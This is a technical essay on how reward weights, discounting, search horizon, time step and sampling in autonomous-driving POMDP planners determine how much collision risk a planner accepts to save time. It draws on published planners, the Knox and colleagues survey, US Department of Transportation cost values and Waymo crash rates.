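With the weights of Bouton and colleagues, the planner loses 20 points for each second of delay and scores 2,100 points less for crashing than for arriving. The indifference probability for one second is 20/2,100, or 0.95%. With ten seconds of driving still to go, the exact formula gives 20/1,900, or 1.05%. To save five seconds, the planner would accept a collision risk of nearly 5%. A car that made the one-second trade at 100 junctions would save 100 seconds and have about one collision on average.

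Bouton and colleagues use a step penalty of 5, a goal reward of 100 and a collision penalty of 2,000. The goal reward is 20 times the step penalty, and the collision penalty is 20 times the goal reward, although they say they chose the numbers to separate the outcomes by "several orders of magnitude". Because the step penalty accumulates, a crossing that takes 105 seconds has the same return as an immediate crash.

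The indifference probability is the highest estimated collision risk the planner will accept, and it takes much less when it finds a safe gap. The planner had no collisions in 1,000 simulated right turns and two in 1,000 left turns. A simple rule that waited for a gap of at least 4.5 seconds had none in the left turns. The planner crossed 0.4 seconds faster on average, which gained it about 8 points per run, while its collisions lost it about 4, so it scored higher than the rule under its own reward function. This comparison leaves out the 0.8% of the planner's runs that timed out, which could reverse the result. Bouton and colleagues suggest that prediction errors caused the collisions, since the planner's predictions of other cars' positions 2.5 seconds ahead were off by 2.15 metres on average.

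The calculation for Cai and colleagues' crowd-driving planner needs the length of a time step, which their paper doesn't give. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) give it as a tenth of a second in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, and they learned by correspondence that the planner doesn't discount future rewards. The delay penalty is therefore 1 point per second. A collision forfeits no goal reward, because the planner has none, and the collision penalty depends on the vehicle's speed.

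| Planner | Loss from one second of delay | Loss from a collision | Added risk accepted to save one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | 20 | 2,100 | 1 in 105 (0.95%) |
| Cai and colleagues, at 1 m/s | 1 | 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 (0.067%) |
| Cai and colleagues, at 3 m/s | 1 | 9,500 | 1 in 9,500 (0.011%) |

The last column is calculated from the published weights. At the higher speed, the crowd-driving planner accepts about a sixth of the risk for the same saving. Cai and Hsu's later version, which weights delay 40 times as heavily, would accept a risk of 0.42% at 3 metres per second if its steps are also a tenth of a second long. In Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner, standing still for one step when the target speed is 10 metres per second loses a tenth as many points as a collision, so the planner would accept a collision risk of about 10% to avoid one such step.

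### Scoring a crash against a parked car

A planner already at a junction chooses between going and waiting. A more basic comparison is between driving and not setting out at all. Knox and colleagues, a team from Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, built two tests on this comparison in work first released as a preprint in 2021.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" surveys 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely, often using details obtained through correspondence with the researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the tests. Most of the nine concern learned policies rather than POMDP planners, the exception being the planner of Cai and colleagues.

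In the first test, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. Almost anyone would say the parked car did better, but seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes a higher return. One of the seven comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.

One reward function for driving through a roundabout can score a car that crashes higher than one that stays parked. Every tenth of a second, the car gains as many points as its speed in metres per second, up to 5, and loses 0.1 points for delay. Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route driven at 5 metres per second, with a crash halfway, after 12.5 seconds or 125 steps. By then the car has earned 625 points for speed and lost 12.5 for delay. The collision subtracts 10 points, about what the car earns in a fifth of a second, and leaving the lane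 subtracts 1, for a return of 601.5. A car that stays parked loses 0.1 points at each of 500 steps until time runs out, for a return of −50.

A reward function like this one has no indifference probability, because driving scores higher than staying parked even if a crash halfway is certain. The failure comes from combining a positive reward for speed with a small collision penalty. A speed term that is zero at the target speed and negative below it, like the one Bai and colleagues use, can't accumulate positive reward before a crash.

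### Distance driven per collision

The second test applies to the two reward functions that passed the first. It adds a third outcome, a successful trip, and asks how often trips must succeed for driving to score the same as staying parked. If p is now the probability of a crash, the condition is:

return when parked = (1 − p) · return of a successful trip + p · return of a crash

Knox and colleagues use the probability of success instead, but the results are the same. They then convert the answer into the distance driven per collision:

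distance per collision = ((1 − p)/p + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that the car completes before crashing.

Isele and colleagues used one of the two reward functions to train a policy for crossing junctions where the view is blocked. The policy loses 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre crossing that takes four seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds for the parked car.

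| Outcome | Delay | Collision | Goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway, after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Parked for 20 seconds | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | −0.2 | 0 | +1 | 0.8 |

Staying parked loses 1.8 points compared with crossing successfully, and crashing loses 10.9. The indifference probability is therefore 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. This is about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km. Of the 1.8 points, 0.8 are for 16 seconds of extra delay and 1 is for the lost goal reward. The goal reward raises the indifference probability because it more than doubles the loss from staying parked, from 0.8 to 1.8, but increases the loss from crashing only from 9.9 to 10.9.

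Cai and colleagues' planner is the most cautious of the nine by this measure. A successful 40-metre drive takes 29.6 seconds and returns −31.42, while staying parked for two minutes returns −120. Knox and colleagues report a return of −515.71 for a crash, but this appears to be a misprint, because the reward formula gives about −2,342 and only that value fits the rest of their calculation. Using that value, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the collision probability is 3.8%, or 1.02 km per collision.

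For comparison, the paper estimates how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Drivers in their fifties travelled furthest and 16- and 17-year-olds least. A rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, based on a study that found 37 times the risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, is about 2,000 km per collision. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would accept a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

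The exact distances depend on arbitrary choices. If the parked car in the crowd-driving example waited four minutes instead of two, its return would fall to −240 and the resulting distance to 0.42 km. If its delay penalty stopped while it was parked, staying put would score higher than even a successful drive, because this reward function contains only penalties. The comparison with people is also rough, because the planner's vehicle averages about 1.35 metres per second in a crowd of pedestrians and its simulator counts contacts that nobody would report to the police. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough that a wide gap should remain after such corrections.

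### Whether a realistic penalty stops the car from moving

Knox and colleagues consider an objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward function, which is that a low collision penalty can help with training. A reinforcement learner starts out driving badly. If the penalty is realistic, the learner may correctly estimate that its current driving is too dangerous and settle on never moving. It then gains no experience and never improves.

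They reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the learner drives, so the penalty would have to rise as the learner improved. But the reward function is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the learner improves. They recommend setting a realistic penalty first, then either starting from a policy that already drives well or beginning training with a reduced penalty and raising it to its full value. The temporary reduction is a form of reward shaping and doesn't affect the final task once it ends.

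The objection doesn't apply in that form to a POMDP planner, because it simulates possible futures and can discover that driving is possible without actually crashing. Raising the penalty gradually wouldn't help either, because the planner has no training period. The objection does apply to some extent to hybrids such as the planner of Cai and colleagues, because a very large, rare penalty makes returns harder for a neural network to predict.

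A planner can also refuse to move because its predictions are too pessimistic. Every gap in the traffic then appears to carry some risk, and a high enough collision penalty makes that risk outweigh any delay. Even the lenient weights of Bouton and colleagues didn't prevent time-outs, which became more common in their tests as traffic grew denser. An engineer can lower the penalty to get the car moving, but then the penalty is compensating for a bad prediction model. If someone later improves the model, the car will take more real risk than before to save the same amount of time.

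### Pricing the terms in money

Choosing weights is difficult partly because collisions, delay and comfort have no common unit. Knox and colleagues propose using money. Each term would be the change in expected costs and benefits to everyone affected, so the terms could be added without further weights. They knew of no driving system that optimised such a reward. They also point out that some terms are hard to price, since breaking a traffic law can lead to time lost in court or in prison as well as a fine.

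Collision and delay terms are among the easier ones to set because governments already price both. Rules that improve safety sometimes slow travel, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*, so officials need a way to compare safety with travel time. They value safety using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

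The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values a life at $13.7 million and an hour of one person's travel time at $21.80, both in 2024 dollars. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, raises the value of a life to $14.2 million, but that is in 2025 dollars, so the calculation here uses the earlier figure to match the travel-time value. Dividing $13.7 million by $21.80 gives about 628,000 hours, or 72 years. At these values, saving one person one second justifies adding a risk of death of about 1 in 2.3 billion.

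Training slides from the US Department of Transportation apply the same prices to a hypothetical railway crossing that delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and has seen seven deaths in ten years. Separating the road from the railway would save travel time worth $403,155 a year and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million a year. The time saved, more than 12,000 vehicle-hours a year, accounts for less than a twentieth of the benefit.

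### Fatal and minor collisions

Most collisions are not fatal, so a planner that assigned the value of a life to each one would be far too cautious. The US Department of Transportation (2024) gives separate average costs for three types of crash, in 2023 dollars. With travel time valued at $21.10 per person per hour and an average of 1.52 people in a car, delaying a car by one second costs about 0.9 cents. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

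| Type of crash | Average cost | Equivalent delay to one car | Added risk justified by saving one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | $9,500 | 12 days | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Injury | $329,500 | 1.2 years | 1 in 37 million |
| Fatal | $14.8 million | 53 years | 1 in 1.7 billion |

These values are a year older than those in the training slides, but the ratio of the value of a life to the value of an hour of travel differs by less than 1% between the two sources.

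On the same scale, a collision is equivalent to 105 seconds of delay, or about 94 cents, under the weights of Bouton and colleagues. Under those of Cai and colleagues, hitting a pedestrian costs about $13 at 1 metre per second and $85 at 3 metres per second. Bouton and colleagues would need to raise their penalty from 2,000 points to about 21 million to match the cost of even a crash that only damages property, and to about 740 million to match that of an average injury crash.

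These weights matter most when a planner has no option that is both safe and quick. Nobody proposed them for public roads, and a crash in a simulator hurts no one. Few collisions in simulation would not justify using the same penalties in a real car.

Using the official figures directly could instead make the car too cautious. If a planner can't estimate the risk of an injury crash at a busy junction as lower than 1 in 10,000, then at 37 million seconds per injury crash, the expected penalty for going equals 3,700 seconds of delay, and the car would wait for up to about an hour. A realistic penalty requires predictions and a search that can distinguish between very small risks.

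It also requires an estimate of how bad each collision would be. The penalty for a particular collision can be an average over its possible results:

C = Σ P(severity | speed, type of road user) × cost of that severity

In an example with invented probabilities, one collision has a 90% chance of causing only damage and a 10% chance of injury, for an expected cost of about $41,500. Another has a 48% chance of causing only damage, a 50% chance of injury and a 2% chance of death, for an expected cost of about $465,000. Almost two-thirds of the second figure comes from the 2% chance of death. Errors in estimating rare deaths therefore affect the penalty more than errors in estimating common injuries.

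The cost of an injury also varies widely with its severity. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, sets the loss of quality of life from each injury as a fraction of the value of a life. The fraction is 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. On this scale, a death counts for as much as 333 minor injuries. Medical bills and lost work are added separately.

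In Cai and colleagues' reward function, the penalty for a collision at 6 metres per second is 73 times the penalty for one at a standstill. That range may be enough for a vehicle that never exceeds 22 km/h. A planner for faster roads would need penalties for outcomes ranging from a scratched bumper to a death, and the official costs of these differ by a factor of more than 1,500.

### Who bears the risk and who saves the time

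A reward function combines a passenger's saved time and a pedestrian's added risk into one score, as if both affected the same person. People often accept risk to save themselves time, but here one person may gain while another is hurt. The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to reduce their own risk, so using it doesn't show that a pedestrian has agreed to take on risk to save a passenger time.

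How much this matters depends on where the car drives. The US Department of Transportation cites an estimate that only 10% of crash costs for cars and other light vehicles are external, meaning that they fall on people other than those who chose to make the trip. The figure for large trucks is about 17%. These are averages over all kinds of driving. A golf cart moving at walking pace through a crowd poses little danger to its own passengers, so nearly all the risk is external.

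A planner that saves time for its own vehicle can delay others. In the right-turn tests of Bouton and colleagues, the planner crossed 0.08 seconds faster on average than the simple waiting rule, but other traffic spent 0.26 seconds longer braking. The researchers acknowledge that the reward function had no term for disturbing other drivers. Adding one would have made the planner's small gain look worse, and possibly turned it into a loss.

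The US Department of Transportation values time spent walking, waiting or standing at $38.80 an hour, nearly twice the general rate for travel. At these rates, if a car with one passenger does not yield and a pedestrian waits for as long as the passenger saves, the pedestrian's loss is worth more than the passenger's gain, even before counting the collision risk. A fixed delay penalty is the same for a full car and an empty one, even though an empty robotaxi saves no time for anyone except a customer who may be waiting for it.

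The US Department of Transportation encourages grant applicants to analyse who gains and who loses from a project, but it doesn't recommend extra weights for particular groups. It uses national averages for everyone, so a rich passenger's hour counts the same as a poor passenger's. A planner could do the same. If it instead gives more weight to harm outside the car, someone has to decide how much more. Knox and colleagues expect the answer to vary between regions and manufacturers, and they found no established method for measuring how well a reward function serves the people it affects.

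### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo publishes the best current measure of driving outcomes, as opposed to the reward weights behind them. It is the largest American robotaxi operator to publish detailed comparisons of its cars' crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of March 2026, its cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
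|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Waymo's updated record covers more than 270 million miles up to the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Up to March, Waymo counted 6 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 81 expected from the benchmark, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 56 expected.

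The human benchmark is one injury crash per 410,000 km, and Waymo's rate is one per 2.3 million km. Under the most cautious reward function in the survey by Knox and colleagues, driving with one collision per kilometre would be acceptable. The comparison isn't exact, since most simulated contacts would injure nobody, but the distances differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, excludes freeways, and allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjustment can't account for some differences, such as time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are therefore little evidence of how the cars would perform on rural roads. They also don't show what collision penalty, if any, the software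 uses, because good sensors and predictions reduce crashes whatever the weights are.

However, the rates can be combined with the official prices to estimate roughly how much delay a safer car could justify. At $329,500 per injury crash, the expected cost is $1.29 a mile at the human benchmark rate and 23 cents at Waymo's. The difference equals the cost of about two minutes of delay per mile for a car with average occupancy. This estimate is probably too high, because the benchmark includes unreported injuries, many of them presumably minor. If the true cost per crash were a tenth as large, the safer car could justify about 12 seconds of delay per mile.

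## How horizon, discounting, time step and sampling change what a penalty does

Calculating an indifference probability from reward values alone assumes that the planner looks ahead to the end of the trip, counts later rewards in full and averages over every possible future. Online planners usually look only part of the way ahead, many discount later rewards, and all average over a limited sample of futures, so two planners with identical reward functions can drive differently.

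Cai and Hsu made such a comparison in simulated traffic with 110 road users and 0.3 seconds of search per decision. One planner searched unaided, and the other used neural networks to guide its search and estimate what would happen after the search ended. The unaided planner averaged 3.53 metres per second and had a near miss in 1% of time steps, compared with 2.74 metres per second and 0.57% for the best-trained version of the guided planner. Both used the same reward function, so the guided planner's slower driving was not due to a higher collision penalty. It also scored better under that function, which shows that the unaided planner was driving faster than its rewards justified.

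### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, a vehicle that loses c points at every step and waits forever has a finite total loss:

c + γ · c + γ² · c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Bouton and colleagues subtract about 5 points per step for delay and 2,000 for a collision, but don't give their discount factor. The table shows the total delay penalty for waiting forever under four possible discount factors.

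| Discount factor | Loss from waiting forever |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 500 |
| 0.9975 | 2,000 |
| 0.999 | 5,000 |

If the discount factor is below 0.9975, waiting forever scores better than crashing immediately. Above 0.9975, a long enough wait scores worse than an immediate crash, and with a factor of 0.999 the two are equal after about 128 seconds of waiting. A change in the third decimal place of the discount factor can therefore reverse which outcome scores better.

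Discounting also changes more ordinary trade-offs, in a direction that depends on how the reward function penalizes delay. Suppose the planner takes four steps a second and uses a discount factor of 0.95. The vehicle can wait one second, or go now and risk a collision two seconds from now. The destination is ten seconds away.

Without discounting, a speed penalty and a fixed delay penalty would lead the planner to accept the same collision risk. The speed penalty for waiting applies immediately, while a collision two seconds away is discounted to 66% of its full penalty, so the planner accepts about 1.4 times the undiscounted risk. The fixed delay penalty applies to the four steps that waiting adds at the end of the trip, where each is discounted to about 12% of its full value, so the planner accepts less than a fifth of the undiscounted risk. Both risk comparisons leave out the goal reward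 and the delay that a crash cuts short.

### Horizon and time step

Kollarčík and Hanzálek's planner loses 10,000 points for a crash and 800 for each step it stands still where the target speed is 8 metres per second. Standing still for 12.5 steps would therefore lose as much as a crash. But the planner searches only five steps ahead and estimates the rest with a three-step lookahead, so in any future it considers, standing still loses at most 6,400 points, which is always less than a crash.

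Suppose an engineer lengthened the search to ten steps to make the driving more careful. With the lookahead, the planner would then consider 13 steps, and standing still for all of them would lose 10,400 points. If a crash ended the simulated run, a planner that found no way through the traffic would choose to crash at once rather than wait, because crashing would lose fewer points. The collision penalty would have been too low before the change as well, but the problem would only become apparent with the longer search.

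With a short horizon, a collision can stay outside the planner's window until the car can no longer stop in time, and until then the collision penalty has no effect. A car travelling at 8 metres per second needs four seconds and 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the strongest braking this planner can choose. With steps of a quarter of a second, the search and lookahead together cover two seconds.

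Changing the length of a step also changes the penalty per second of delay. Kollarčík and Hanzálek subtract the same number of points per step whether the step lasts a second or a quarter of a second. The table, calculated from their weights, shows the effect on a stationary car when the target speed is 8 metres per second.

| Time step | Time covered by search and lookahead | Loss per second standing still | Added risk accepted to avoid one second standing still |
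|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 s | 800 | 8% |
| 0.5 s | 4 s | 1,600 | 16% |
| 0.25 s | 2 s | 3,200 | 32% |

The last column applies to a planner that penalizes each collision once. If the planner applied the penalty at every step in which two vehicles overlap, shorter steps would also raise the total collision penalty, and the accepted risk would change less.

To compare results, Kollarčík and Hanzálek multiply each total reward by the step length. This puts the speed penalties on a common scale, but it also shrinks the penalty for a single collision from 10,000 points to 2,500 at the shortest step. The scaling doesn't affect the planner's choices.

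A designer can avoid the problem by writing delay and speed penalties as points per second and multiplying them by the step length. One-off terms, such as collision or arrival, stay the same. The designer also needs to convert the discount factor, because 0.95 per one-second step corresponds to about 0.987 per quarter-second step.

If a paper omits the step length, readers can't work out how much risk its planner would accept to save a second. At 3 metres per second, Cai and Hsu's planner would accept a 0.42% risk if each step lasts a tenth of a second, but only 0.13% if each step lasts a third of a second. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) specifies the longer step for a closely related planner.

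### When a crash ends the simulation

In the search Bai and colleagues describe, the upper estimate for a future with a collision is the collision penalty alone. The vehicle gets no goal reward, but it also incurs no more speed penalties. This is realistic, since a vehicle that has hit someone doesn't continue its trip.

The delay penalty avoided by crashing is small on a short manoeuvre but grows with the length of the trip. With the weights of Bouton and colleagues and 60 seconds to go, it is 1,200 points, so a crash scores only 900 points less than arriving. The risk the planner would accept to save one second rises from about 1% to 2.2%, assuming no discounting and a horizon long enough to include the arrival. The same collision penalty therefore makes the planner less cautious at the start of a long trip than near its end.

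Positive rewards have the opposite effect. In Liu's planner, which rewards speed, a crash forfeits all the reward the vehicle would have earned later, so the effective penalty is highest at the start of the trip.

One remedy is to keep subtracting the delay penalty after a crash, as if the vehicle were stuck at the scene. A vehicle that crashes at once then loses C + c/(1 − γ), and one that waits forever loses c/(1 − γ), so the crash is worse by exactly C, whatever the discount factor. However, a crash now also scores much worse than arriving late, by an amount that depends on γ or on the time limit. This makes the planner more cautious than the listed collision penalty suggests, and any calculation of its indifference probability has to include the extra loss.

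Letting the vehicle drive on after a collision also removes the saving, but the vehicle can then still collect the goal reward after crashing.

### Rewards beyond the horizon

If the goal lies beyond the horizon, a planner needs an estimate of the value after the last step of the search.

Bai and colleagues use a lower and an upper estimate, and the true value should lie between them. For the lower estimate, the planner continues the simulation with a simple rule that accelerates, holds speed or brakes according to the distance to the nearest pedestrian. For the upper estimate, it assumes that the vehicle drives to its destination at top speed with nobody in the way, and discounts the goal reward by the number of steps this would take. If each step lasts a third of a second, their 90-step search covers 30 seconds, in which the golf cart can travel at most 45 metres. This is less than the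 length of the plaza, so some destinations would enter the calculation only through these estimates.

Cai and Hsu train a neural network to predict the value instead, so the planner can search fewer steps ahead. With nine possible actions, each extra step can make the tree nine times as large. The planner limits the network's prediction to the range between a lower and an upper estimate from simulation. In a test without this limit, the planner became too optimistic. It seldom slowed down during training and had more near misses throughout, so the error in the estimated future value had much the same effect as a lower collision penalty.

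Another way to bring a distant goal into a short search is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, for instance according to its distance from the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

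F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over N steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᴺ · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan. If the trip runs to its end, and Φ is zero in every state where a trip can end, the first part disappears. The shaping then adds the same amount to every plan and can't change which is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

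When a search stops early, at step N, potential-based shaping leaves the term γᴺ · Φ(s_N) in the return. This has the same effect as using Φ to estimate the value of the last state.

For example, suppose a car is 30 metres from the far side of a junction, its delay cost is 20 points a second and its target speed is 10 metres per second. Φ is minus the delay cost of covering the remaining distance at the target speed, or −2 points for each metre left. The search covers 3.75 seconds and doesn't discount. Without shaping, a car that advances 20 metres and a car that stays put both lose 75 points. With shaping, the first car gains 40 points, the delay cost of the two seconds it takes to drive 20 metres at the target speed.

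*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, by Eck, Soh and colleagues, extends the method to online POMDP planning to correct poor behaviour caused by short horizons without searching further ahead. The potentials depend on the quality of the planner's belief. In driving, a designer could use such a potential to favour plans that end with more certainty about a pedestrian's intention, even if that knowledge would only become useful after the horizon.

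The guarantee that shaping can't change the best policy doesn't hold for a search that stops early. *On The Sample Efficiency Of Abstractions And Potential-based Reward Shaping* (2024) analyses this effect of finite horizons as a bias. This bias is the reason to use shaping in a planner with a short horizon, but how useful it is depends on the potential. A potential that ignores traffic will favour rushing towards a blocked junction.

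Faster solvers may reduce the need for such estimates. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) introduced an online solver that considerably outperformed existing ones in tests that included a problem of about 150 steps. At four steps a second, that would be about 37 seconds of driving.

### Collisions that the search never samples

If a collision has probability p and the planner draws K independent futures, the chance that none of them contains the collision is (1 − p)ᴷ.

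| Sampled futures | Collision risk 1 in 100 | Collision risk 1 in 1,000 | Collision risk 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 99.95% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0 | 5% | 99.7% |

These are realistic sample sizes. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) used 100 futures on the test vehicle and 500 in most of its other experiments. Kollarčík and Hanzálek simulate 3,000 by default, but their solver divides them among the actions, so each action gets fewer.

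A collision penalty, however large, does not affect the planner's choice if the search never samples a collision. Suppose going now saves 5 points of delay but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a 10,000-point collision. The expected collision loss is 10 points, more than the 5 points saved, so the planner should wait. With 500 samples, 61% of searches find no collision and choose to go. Raising the penalty to 10 million points would not change that percentage.

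Replanning gives the planner more chances to find the collision. If it runs three independent searches in a second, the chance that all three miss the collision is 22%. But by the time a later search finds it, the vehicle may have accelerated too much to stop.

Sampling limits, in practice, how cautious a realistic penalty can make a planner. A planner needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of drawing an event of probability p at least once. A designer can set the collision penalty high enough that the car should refuse to save one second at a one-in-a-million risk of collision, but the planner would have to simulate about three million futures per decision to have a 95% chance of including that collision.

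### Why large penalties make estimates noisier

Searches that do sample a rare collision tend to overestimate its risk. One collision in 500 futures makes a 1-in-1,000 risk look like 1 in 500, and a one-in-a-million risk look 2,000 times as high as it is. The typical error in the expected collision penalty, its standard error, is

C · √(p · (1 − p)/K)

With a penalty of 10,000, a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 and 500 samples, the standard error of the estimated penalty is about 14 points, which is more than the expected penalty of 10 points. Doubling the penalty doubles the error. The differences in delay and comfort between two actions may be only a few points and don't grow with the penalty, so a higher penalty makes them smaller relative to the error. A car with a very high collision penalty may therefore brake at one decision and accelerate at the next because the two searches drew different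 samples.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far a plan from such a search can fall short of the best plan. The limit is proportional to the range of the rewards and to 1/(1 − γ), so raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes it five times as large. Actual errors can be much smaller than this worst case.

A puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors shows what can happen when a planner rarely samples a large penalty. The tiger has only a 1% chance of being behind the right-hand door, but opening that door when it is there loses 10,000 points. Opening a safe door earns 10 points. Listening loses 1 point and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. The DESPOT planner averaged −2.2 points with 500 samples. A version that sampled the rare case far more often averaged 3.7 and came close to the best possible score with only 32 samples.

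### Sampling dangerous futures more often

That version uses importance sampling. The planner draws futures from an altered distribution q, in which dangerous events are more common than under the true distribution p. It then corrects for the change by weighting the return of each future:

estimated value = (1/K) · Σ (p/q) · return

Suppose the planner samples 500 futures and draws a 1-in-1,000 collision as if its probability were 1 in 5. About 100 of the futures then contain the collision, and each of those gets a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. The expected loss from a 10,000-point penalty is still 0.2 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 10 points, so oversampling doesn't exaggerate the danger, but the estimate's typical error falls from 14 points to 0.9.

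Luo and colleagues chose which events to sample more often by studying near-collisions of their vehicle, a single-seat scooter with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second in these tests. They found three main causes that DESPOT had failed to sample: a pedestrian suddenly heading somewhere else, the brakes failing to respond for several steps in a row, and a distracted pedestrian walking straight into the vehicle.

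They then staged a scene in which a man walked towards a shop and abruptly turned towards a garage. With ordinary DESPOT, almost none of the samples had him going to the garage. The scooter accelerated and had to make an emergency stop when he turned. With importance sampling, the scooter held its speed while he walked towards the shop, slowed down when he turned, and let him pass.

Because a single staged scene is weak evidence, they also ran 15,000 simulated trials with each method, in which the vehicle drove ten metres among six pedestrians. Importance sampling reduced the collision rate by a factor of nearly four, with similar travel times and smoothness. Raising the collision penalty barely reduced collisions, which fits the explanation that the planner was missing the dangerous futures altogether. However, the collision rates were below 1 in 1,000. If these are rates per trial, each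 method had fewer than 15 collisions, so the factor of four is only approximate.

Choosing the events by hand is hard in traffic with many kinds of road user, so Danesh and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. For each of the 20 nearest road users, the network sets how often the planner samples each possible route. It learns to minimise the planner's expected return, while the planner searches for the plan with the highest return. In one case, a vehicle alongside was more likely to merge away from the ego vehicle than towards it. The network gave more weight to the dangerous merge, and the planner slowed down.

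In 400 simulated drives, this method had half the collision rate of the better of two DESPOT planners and travelled 13% further. The planners all used the same reward function, with a collision penalty of only 20 × (v² + 0.5) and a penalty of up to 1 point per step for driving slowly. Better sampling therefore improved both safety and progress without any change to the weights. The simulations left out sensor errors and hidden road users, so they don't show how well the method handles either.

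### How much search two real junctions required

Kollarčík and Hanzálek tested how much search their planner needed. They used aerial recordings of traffic at a roundabout and a three-way junction, and put their simulated ego vehicle in place of a car that had to yield. The other cars followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the ego vehicle. They ran 50 simulations of each combination of settings, with time steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds.

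The ego vehicle shared the roundabout with two other cars. Most settings produced no crashes, but crashes became common when the search was too limited.

| Setting | Default | Where crashes became common |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 5 steps | 1 step, if steps lasted 0.5 s or less |
| Particles (sampled states that represent the belief) | 300 | 100 or fewer |
| Episodes (simulated futures) | 3,000 | 500 or fewer |
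| Exploration constant | 20,000 | Below 10,000, mainly with 1 s steps |

Beyond these thresholds, more search improved the results little and took much longer. With the default settings and one-second steps, a laptop needed six seconds of computing for about eight seconds of driving. Shortening the steps to a quarter of a second raised the computing time to 24 seconds, and also using 10,000 episodes and 2,000 particles raised it to 118 seconds. Of the combinations timed, only the first ran fast enough for a moving car.

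The thresholds indicate where the planner often fails, but they don't establish where it is safe, because a planner that crashed in 6% of crossings would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 simulations without a crash.

At the three-way junction, the other car had the right of way but turned off without crossing the ego vehicle's path. The planner could not predict this at first, so it was sensible to slow down until the other car's route was clear. Yet rewards were higher with short horizons and small samples, because the search missed the possible collision and the ego vehicle kept its speed. An engineer who tuned the search by average reward at this junction alone would therefore choose settings that led to crashes at the roundabout.

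Rewards at the three-way junction were generally lower with quarter-second steps than with half-second steps. Kollarčík and Hanzálek attribute this to the planner losing relatively less by delaying a decision when it can make decisions more often. But a shorter step also increases the penalty for each second of delay and reduces the time that five steps cover, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

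### Scaling the exploration constant

The exploration constant c sets the size of the solver's bonus for rarely tried actions. The solver next simulates the action with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus:

Q(b, a) + c · √(ln n / nₐ)

Here n is the number of simulations so far from this belief, and nₐ is the number that used action a.

Suppose the solver has run 100 simulations, 90 of them with action A and four with action B. One of B's four ended in a 10,000-point crash, so B's average is about 2,500 points lower than A's. With c = 20,000, B's exploration bonus is about 17,000 points larger than A's, so the solver tries B again. With c = 1,000, B's bonus is only about 850 points larger, so the solver stays with A, which amounts to assigning B a 25% crash risk on the basis of four samples.

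If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap between the averages grows to 25,000 points, and c = 20,000 is too small unless it also rises tenfold. Raising only the collision penalty to make the car more careful causes a similar problem, because the solver gives up sooner on actions that did badly by chance in their first few simulations. Some of those actions may be the safest available.

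Kollarčík and Hanzálek's threshold for the exploration constant c equals their collision penalty. Bouton and colleagues set c to 20, a hundredth of their 2,000-point collision penalty. With that value, an action tried once would have an exploration bonus of only about 74 points after a million simulations. If that one trial ended in a crash, the solver would in effect never try the action again during that search, although it could reconsider it at the next decision a quarter of a second later.

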